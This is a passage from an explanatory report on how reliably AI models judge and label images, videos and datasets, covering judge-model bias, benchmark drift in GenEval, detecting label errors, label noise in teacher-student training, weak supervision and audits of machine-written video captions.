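GPT-5.4 gave lower scores than Google's judge, by an average of 3.4 points for Google's two generators and 2.4 points for OpenAI's two. If each judge favored its own company's generators by about a point, that would explain the difference, but the scores of ByteDance's two generators fell by 3.2 points even though neither judge was ByteDance's, so the evidence is weak. The top three systems kept their places, while the next three, which are within about a point of each other, changed order. That order means little, because Seedream 5.0's score varied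 by 3 points when Zheng and colleagues repeated both generation and scoring on one type of task.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the judge model's family has limited influence. That seems right for the judge's answers, but their test doesn't cover the checklist questions, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote and which stayed the same. Five human auditors found only 37 of 2,962 questions to be incorrect, ambiguous or unanswerable, but they didn't look for requirements that Gemini had left out. The judge's answers are a larger source of error than the questions. Gemini 3 Pro matched the majority of five people on 85.3% of 5,924 decisions (kappa 0.64), while agreement among the people had an alpha of 0.88.

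Automatic scorers may also rate labels written by a model higher than labels written by people. *AutoVQA-G* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared the original human-written questions and answers about photographs in two datasets with new ones written by GPT-4o. All three automatic scorers rated GPT-4o's higher on both datasets. On the VizWiz dataset, one scorer, VQAScore, gave GPT-4o's questions and answers 0.907 and the human-written ones 0.762.

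Each answer also came with a box around the relevant object. For GPT-4o's annotations, a separate detector drew the box. A fresh set of human boxes served as the standard, and this time the human annotations scored higher. The original human boxes overlapped the new ones by 63% on average, and GPT-4o's by 47%. The two results concern different parts of the annotation, so GPT-4o may have written better questions while its detector drew worse boxes. But the automatic scores alone are not enough to conclude that GPT-4o's labels are better than human ones.

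### Scores that fell behind the systems they measure

A scorer that works well at first can become less accurate as the tested systems improve. GenEval, a popular benchmark for image generators, dates from 2023 and has 553 prompts about simple properties such as colours, counts and positions. Its automatic scorer combines an object detector trained on COCO photographs with CLIP, which identifies colours, rather than using a multimodal model. When the benchmark came out, the scorer matched human judgements on 83% of images.

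Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had three people judge every image from eight generators, with these results:

| Image generator | Automatic score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 |
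| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 |

The scorer was accurate for the oldest generators but underrated the newest by up to 17.7 points. It ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people ranked Gemini first. Papers often report improvements of only 2 to 3 points on this benchmark, so the scorer's error can be several times larger than the improvement.

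Newer generators produce pictures that look less like those the detector learned from, so it makes more mistakes on them. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. For example, dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel a bench.

The errors also hid that the benchmark had become too easy. When given longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, four of the generators scored between 94.8% and 96.7% with human judges. Their automatic scores were 80 to 87%, so they still seemed to have plenty of room to improve.

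Replacing the detector with a multimodal model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kamath and colleagues tried three generations of Qwen models as judges, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With a method called VQAScore, the judge receives the whole prompt, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{image, "Does this image show [prompt]?"})$$

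Each judge separated correct from incorrect images well for generators that came out before it, and less well for those that came out later.

The researchers' own method, Soft-TIFA, held up better. It asks one question about each of the N objects, attributes and relations in the prompt, then combines the probabilities of the right answers:

$$\text{Soft-TIFA} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

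With Qwen3-VL as the judge, a correct image outscored an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Asking narrow questions may make the scores less sensitive to changes in the overall look of the images, although Kamath and colleagues warn that this method could drift too.

Soft-TIFA is more useful for ranking systems than for estimating how often they succeed. Human raters found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got every part of the prompt right in 31.0% of cases, but its Soft-TIFA score was 44.6. The formula gives partial credit. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to the three parts of a prompt, the score is 0.43, but a person would mark the image wrong.

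Developers of image generators have begun to allow for these problems. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports its GenEval results "for reference only" because they differ from human preference. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official judge, Qwen3-VL 8B, and InternVL3.5 38B, which answers the same questions. The second judge is a sensible precaution because one of the systems in the study, Qwen-Image-2512, is related to the official judge. But both judges date from 2025, so they could become less reliable on images from new generators at the same time. Regular human checks of images from the newest systems would reveal this.

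### Finding errors in human labels

Models can also improve a benchmark by finding mistakes in its human-written labels. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) tested this on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes in which people drew a box around each car, pedestrian and other object. The researchers randomly changed about 30% of the annotations in a test set by moving boxes, swapping classes, deleting boxes and adding boxes where there was no object.

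A conventional detector first flagged the places where its predictions disagreed with the annotations. For each place, a multimodal model then judged from the image, with the box drawn on it, whether the box contained the named object and fitted it well enough. The false-alarm rates in the table are approximate and were calculated from precision, recall and the 30% error rate. The last two columns cover only the errors that the detector flagged.

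| Model | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Wrong classes found | Misplaced boxes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 6.5% | 95% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 83% | 7.0% | 96% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55% | 99% | 0.2% | 57% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 45% | 89% | 2.4% | 38% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, fine-tuned | 92% | 94% | 2.5% | 97% | 90% |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found nearly all the wrong class labels but missed more than a third of the misplaced bounding boxes. After fine-tuning on examples of such errors, Llama detected misplaced boxes nearly as well as wrong labels.

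Real datasets usually have error rates far below 30%, so false alarms matter more. If 200 of 10,000 boxes were wrong, GPT-4.1 would flag about 800 boxes at the same rates, and only 160 of those would be real errors. Having people check only the flagged boxes would still save a lot of work, but deleting them automatically would remove about 640 good labels. DeepSeek-VL2 would flag only about 130 boxes, and roughly four in five would be real errors, but it would miss almost every misplaced box.

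Results also depend on the detector. On nuImages, a larger dataset of street scenes, Vasa and colleagues used a detector trained on faulty labels, and only 19% of the places it picked out contained errors. With an off-the-shelf Llama model as the second step, the system found 44% of the errors, and 30% of its flags were correct. Random changes may also be easier to spot than the mistakes people make. However, AutoVDC found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI's original annotations.

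The audit by Mohammad and Younis examined real mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not shown the labels or the models' answers, classified 722 of the 837 suspect labels as wrong and another 107 as unclear. The human checker confirmed 24 of the 27 flagged errors they could decide, and found one error among 14 items that Claude had not flagged.

Checking only the labels that models disagree with makes the cleaning one-sided. It removes wrong labels that lower the models' scores, but leaves those that raise them because the models make the same mistake as the annotator. Every model then appears more accurate, partly because the remaining errors favour it. Also auditing a random sample gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Of the 218 randomly chosen items that Claude could decide, it judged 6 to be wrongly labelled.

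## Model labels as training data

A wrong label in a benchmark takes a point off a system's score, but its effect in a training set is harder to predict. A network trained on labels that are 20% wrong can end up almost perfect, or it can repeat the mistakes. The outcome often depends more on whether the wrong labels follow a pattern than on how many there are. Researchers call the model that writes the labels the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

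### Three kinds of label noise

Suppose two teacher models label 10,000 street photographs, 2,000 of them taken at night, for whether they show a pedestrian. Each model mislabels 2,000 photographs, but the first model's errors are spread randomly across the whole set, while the second mislabels every night scene and no daytime ones.

Of the photographs that clearly show a pedestrian, the first teacher labels 80% "pedestrian" and 20% "none". No visible feature separates the two groups, so the student's best prediction is "pedestrian" for all of them, as it would be with perfect labels. The second teacher labels every night scene with a pedestrian "none". Darkness is easy to detect, so the student can learn to predict "none" for night scenes that contain pedestrians.

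| Best possible student | 20% random flips | Every night scene wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by day | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy at night | 100% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Match with new labels from the same teacher | 80% | 100% |

The last row shows why students need a test on human labels. By the teacher's own labels, the worse student looks perfect.

In a third kind of noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. For example, a teacher might miss 40% of pedestrians but never invent one. By the earlier equation for a reported share, a teacher with recall r and false-alarm rate f marks a share q = f + (r − f)η of similar images positive, where η is the chance that such an image is truly positive. A student that answers "yes" when q is above 50% is using the cut-off

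$$\eta > \frac{0.5-f}{r-f}$$

With 20% random flips, r is 0.8 and f is 0.2, so the cut-off is 0.5, as it should be. For the teacher that misses 40% of pedestrians, the cut-off rises to 0.83, so the student labels many doubtful photographs "none". With a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, as in the earlier example of rule violations, q never exceeds 20%, so the student would never report a violation. It would still rank the videos correctly, and lowering the cut-off to q = 10.5% would correct its labels.

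No single cut-off can fix the labels for night scenes, because r and f depend on the image in those scenes. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls this instance-dependent noise. The paper's measure of this noise is zero when errors depend only on the class, and it grows as the error rate varies more between images. The systematic errors described in earlier sections, such as counting four legs on a three-legged chair, are also instance-dependent.

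### GPT-4o's errors against random ones

Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues (2025) tested the difference directly in *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?*. They drew 9,000 artificial signals as line plots and asked GPT-4o which of ten shapes each one had, such as a straight rise or a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). They then trained the same student model on each of three sets of labels to name the shape from the signal's raw numbers.

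| Training labels | Share correct | Student's accuracy on new signals |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 99.9% |
| True labels with random errors | 80% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 81.7% | 93.1% |

The student trained on GPT-4o's labels made about 13 times as many mistakes as the one trained on labels with random errors, although GPT-4o's labels were slightly more accurate. It still did much better than GPT-4o itself, which scored 80.2% on the new signals. GPT-4o had mislabelled some cubic curves that looked much like others it had labelled correctly, and the student mostly got these right. But GPT-4o had labelled nearly every cubic curve of one form as a sigmoid, and the student learned to do the same.

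Random errors can do harm when they are frequent. When only 40% of the labels were correct, the student averaged only 47%, with large differences between runs. The best decision rule had not changed, because the right shape was still by far the most common label for each kind of signal. According to earlier work that Fujimura and colleagues cite, networks tend to learn the majority pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later, so it helps to stop training before they memorise the errors.

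These signals were clean and the ten classes were equally common, which makes the task easier than most real ones. The task also needed few labels, as the student reached 82% with just 90 correct ones.

### Object detectors trained on automatic labels

A larger comparison comes from Voxel51, a company that sells tools for managing and labelling image data. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) trained small detectors from scratch on either human or automatic labels and tested them against human labels. The automatic labels came from three open-vocabulary detectors, YOLO-World, YOLOE and Grounding DINO, which take a list of class names and return boxes with confidence scores. Open-vocabulary detectors can't follow a codebook or write an answer, so these results are only an indirect guide to multimodal models.

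The table gives the smallest student's mAP50 scores when the teacher kept every box with a confidence above 0.2. The automatic column uses the best teacher for each dataset. mAP50 measures how well the student finds objects, averaged over classes, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Human labels | Automatic labels | Automatic as share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (20 everyday classes) | 0.756 | 0.715 | 95% |
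| COCO (80 everyday classes) | 0.496 | 0.460 | 93% |
| LVIS (1,203 classes, many rare) | 0.087 | 0.064 | 74% |
| BDD (10 classes in driving scenes) | 0.434 | 0.280 | 65% |

Voxel51 announced these results together with a new labelling product in *Zero-shot auto-labeling rivals human performance* (Griffin, Sela and colleagues, 2025). They advertise "up to 95%" of human-level performance, which is the result on the easiest dataset, and costs up to 100,000 times lower. Labelling all four datasets cost $1.18 in computing, compared with an estimated $124,000 for a commercial annotation service. The $1.18 doesn't include any human checking, but the saving would be very large even with a good deal of it.

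The averages also hide classes that the student never learned. On the driving scenes, a student trained on human labels scored 0.313 on "rider", meaning someone on a bicycle or motorcycle. Students trained on labels from YOLO-World or YOLOE scored zero at every confidence threshold in the comparison, because these teachers left riders unlabelled. The researchers suggest that a more descriptive class name might help.

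Surprisingly, a threshold of 0.8 gave the most precise labels but the worst students in all 11 combinations of teacher and dataset. A threshold of 0.2 gave the best student in nine of them and 0.5 in the other two. On VOC, with YOLO-World as the teacher, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the share of correct boxes from about 60% to 94%, but reduced the share of objects they covered from 89% to 56%. The student's score fell from 0.715 to 0.612 overall and from 0.706 to zero on dining tables.

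A likely reason is that the student detector treats everything outside the boxes as background. If a table has no box, the student learns that tables are background, and a strict threshold repeatedly removes the boxes of the same difficult objects. This finding may not apply to image classification, where dropping an uncertain label also removes the photograph from the training set, so the student has fewer examples but isn't trained on a false label.

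### Image classifiers and human review

In the study of discarded computer hardware described earlier, Lobandi and colleagues trained five image classifiers on Qwen3.5's labels. On average, the classifiers matched 71.0% of Qwen3.5's labels on the test images but only 64.4% of the human ones. The first figure overstates their accuracy for the same reason as the last row of the pedestrian table. The second is slightly below Qwen3.5's own 66.2% agreement with the human labels, so here the classifiers did not improve on the model that labeled their training data. They inherited its weakness on images that people had marked "none".

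Human review can close much of the gap. In *ACT as Human*, GPT-4o labels every item, a second model estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review the labels rated most likely to be wrong. This method reduced human work by up to 90%, and on most of the six image and text datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of models trained on fully human labels. A different model was usually better than GPT-4o at finding errors in GPT-4o's labels, though the difference was small.

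Mixing a few corrected labels into the rest is not always enough. If people correct 30% of the mislabelled night scenes, the other 70% keep the opposite label, so the student still learns the wrong label for night scenes. *ACT as Human* addresses this by adapting active M-estimation, which weights each correction by one divided by the item's chance of review, as in the audits described earlier. Each correction would then count 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 times, and on average the night scenes would teach the student the right label. For night scenes, a simpler option is to train only on the human labels.

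Review also fails when reviewers can't fix an error. *Taurus* (2026) tested automatic outlines of body structures in CT scans. Student models trained on these outlines did far worse than those trained on human ones. On one dataset, reviewing the training labels improved the student's results on 33 test scans and worsened them on 3. On another, review made no clear difference. In that dataset, 13 of the 78 training labels had the scan's orientation wrong, and the reviewer's editing commands couldn't correct it.

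### Combining several noisy teachers

Weak supervision methods combine labels from several unreliable sources and train a student model on the result. The best-known system, Snorkel, estimates how accurate each source is without reference labels, using only how often the sources agree.

Three teachers are enough to show the principle. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question, their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate on both answers. If teachers 1 and 2 are right with probabilities a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>, their agreement rate A<sub>12</sub> satisfies

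$$2A_{12}-1 = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

The other two pairs give two more equations, and together they yield

$$2a_1-1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

If teachers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so teacher 1 is right 90% of the time (assuming the teachers do better than chance). Each vote gets the weight log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the teacher's accuracy. A teacher with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.2 and one with 60% has 0.4, so the first can outvote five of the second. Snorkel fits a more general model, which also allows for missing answers and for sources that tend to agree. If two teachers share errors that the model doesn't account for, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

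In *Combining Vision-Language Models and Weak Supervision for Nuanced Vision Classification Tasks*, Tousi, Demby's and colleagues used Snorkel to combine labels from seven small open-weight models, six of them variants of LLaVA. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use, a majority vote was right on 60% of images and Snorkel's combined labels on 62%. A student built on CLIP's image encoder reached 68%. The encoder probably accounts for part of the gain, because a student built on a conventional network reached only 60%.

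The method failed on Hateful Memes, a set of captioned pictures that people had labelled as hateful or not. Snorkel and the majority vote both scored 58%, slightly below the best single model, and the CLIP student scored 53%. A similar classifier trained on human labels had reached 60% in an earlier study. Tousi and colleagues emphasise that their student had the higher F1, 0.66 against 0.48. But the student found 92% of the hateful memes with a precision of only 51%, and labelling every meme hateful would also give an F1 of about 0.66.

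Other methods clean the labels during training. In *Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models as Partial Annotators* (2024), CLIP labels each image under several prompts to produce a short list of candidate labels. Two networks then filter the candidates for each other. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, described earlier, trains a classifier on its mix of model labels and human corrections.

### Video collections with machine-written captions

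Models write more captions than any other kind of training label. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, August 2026) describes a collection of 80 million online videos, 13.5 million hours in total. Qwen3-VL 2B, a very small model, captioned 55 million clips from this collection. It was given up to 32 frames of each clip and asked to describe the video in at most 20 words. The captioned clips add up to 168,000 hours, a little over 1% of the collection.

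To test the captions, the researchers used them to train ViCLIP, a dual-encoder video model. They compared it with a ViCLIP trained on a filtered subset of *InternVid*, an earlier collection of 234 million clips. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy at recognising actions and at matching videos with descriptions.

| Training clips | Score | Score after merging |
|---|---|---|
| InternVid, 10 million | 58.0 | 60.2 |
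| LAION, 10 million | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| LAION, 50 million | 62.0 | 62.6 |

Merging means averaging the trained model's weights with those of the CLIP model it started from. The 2.1-point lead after merging is the fairer figure because InternVid's own published results used merging. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, instead announced the 3.3-point lead without merging. The 2.1-point lead may still be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the merging ratio for their own models but used a fixed ratio for InternVid's. Training on five times as many clips for five times as long added only 0.3 points after merging.

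Both collections have machine-written captions, so comparing them doesn't show whether such captions are better or worse than human ones. For a more direct test, using still images, researchers trained CLIP on 128 million images from DataComp, a collection that pairs web images with the text found beside them. CLIP classified 40% of ImageNet photographs correctly when trained with the original web text, and 23% when trained with short machine captions for the same collection.

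This is probably because web text often includes a specific name, such as a dog's breed, where a short machine caption just mentions a dog. On another task, finding the COCO photograph that matches a description, a CLIP model trained on video frames with short captions ranked the right photograph in its top five 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the model trained on DataComp's web text. The training images also differed, so the captions may explain only part of this gain.

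Giving the captioning model the original text is one way to keep specific names in the captions. *ViMix-14M* (2025) did this for about 14 million videos and reports better results than comparable datasets in video search, video generation and question answering.

### An audit of video captions

Few of these captions have been carefully checked by people. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports an audit of eight popular video-text datasets. The team's best annotators examined just over 20 random samples from each and recorded six types of error. The table shows how many datasets had each type in more than 15% of samples. It leaves out a dataset in which people had edited a model's drafts.

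| Type of error | Human captions (4 datasets) | Machine captions (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong terms, such as "zoom" for a moving camera | 4 | 3 |
| Missing information | 4 | 3 |
| Inaccurate details, such as left for right | 4 | 3 |
| Spelling, grammar or unclear references | 3 | 0 |
| Invented objects or events | 1 | 3 |
| Subjective phrases, such as "warm atmosphere" | 0 | 3 |

(One of the three machine-captioned datasets claims manual quality inspection, but the auditors concluded that a model had written its captions.)

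Human and machine captions share half of these problems, so human captions are a weak standard for a student model's use of camera terms or left and right. The errors characteristic of machine captions are arguably worse for training, because a student can learn to ignore a misspelling, but fluent descriptions of things that aren't in the video teach it to invent things too. The counts are only a rough guide, since the samples are small and a caption with hundreds of words has more room for errors than one with ten.

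Cen and colleagues propose a workflow in which people check and models write:

1. Trained people label the video's basic features, such as the type of shot and the camera movement.
2. A model drafts a caption from the video and these labels.
3. A person writes a critique that explains what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model revises the caption, and the person refines the critique until the caption is accurate.
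5. A second person checks the work, with bonuses for accurate captions and for valid corrections.

Captioning takes about 15 minutes per video, as long as untrained crowd workers needed in a pilot study, but the captions average 405 words instead of 110. The 15 minutes probably exclude the first step, which takes place on a separate platform. Only about 3% of the 600 applicants passed the selection. The finished captions scored 5 out of 5 on every aspect, but the project's own staff rated them.

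Cen and colleagues also used the critiques to compare human and model feedback on the same student model. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B on the captions, the critiques and judgements of which caption was better. They scored its captions with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences match a reference caption.

| Source of the critiques | Caption score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 |
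| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 |
| People, before the second check | 14.8 |
| People, after the second check | 18.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not trained on this data, scored 5.1 on BLEU-4. The metric rewards the dataset's writing style, which the small student model learned in training, so the scores don't show that Gemini is a worse judge of video. Comparing the four students in the table is more informative because all of them were trained on that style. Training on human critiques raised the student's score more than training on Gemini's critiques did, and checking the human critiques twice raised it further.

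### More labels or better ones

The best argument for model labels is that they are cheap enough for a project to have far more of them. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) tested this using only text. With 1,497 tweets in each training set, four classifiers scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher with human labels than with model labels. With 11,451 model labels, 7.6 times as many, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The model labels cost less than $0.70 in total, including the tests to choose the labeling model.

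The money saved on labeling can also pay for a larger student model. In the Voxel51 study, the second-smallest detector scored 0.538 on COCO with automatic labels, compared with 0.496 for the smallest detector with human labels. The second-smallest detector would have scored 0.588 with human labels. Using a larger student works only if it is fast enough for its job.

Applying the same rule to every item, an advantage often claimed for models, removes the random differences between tired or careless annotators and helps when the rule is right. But random errors harm a student model least, so a teacher that consistently applies a wrong rule, as GPT-4o did with the cubic curves, does more harm than an erratic one.

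This is also the main argument against model labels. In the pedestrian example, a student trained on a million photographs labeled by the second teacher would still be wrong on every night scene. A few hundred human labels for the kinds of image where the teacher is weak could improve the student more than another million labels from the teacher.

Model labels can also lose the variety in human judgments. When people disagree about an image, a project can keep their votes as a soft label, for example 60% "sad" and 40% "tired", and train a student model to reproduce the split. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared students trained on synthetic labels with students trained on human ones. When the researchers tested them against new human labels instead of the original labels, performance on images that people disagree about dropped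 by about 23 to 32% for the synthetically trained students and improved by roughly 5 to 11% for those trained on human labels. The images included handwritten digits, a far simpler subject than faces or news, so the size of the effect may not carry over. A prompted model that returns only one label per image gives the student no split to learn from.
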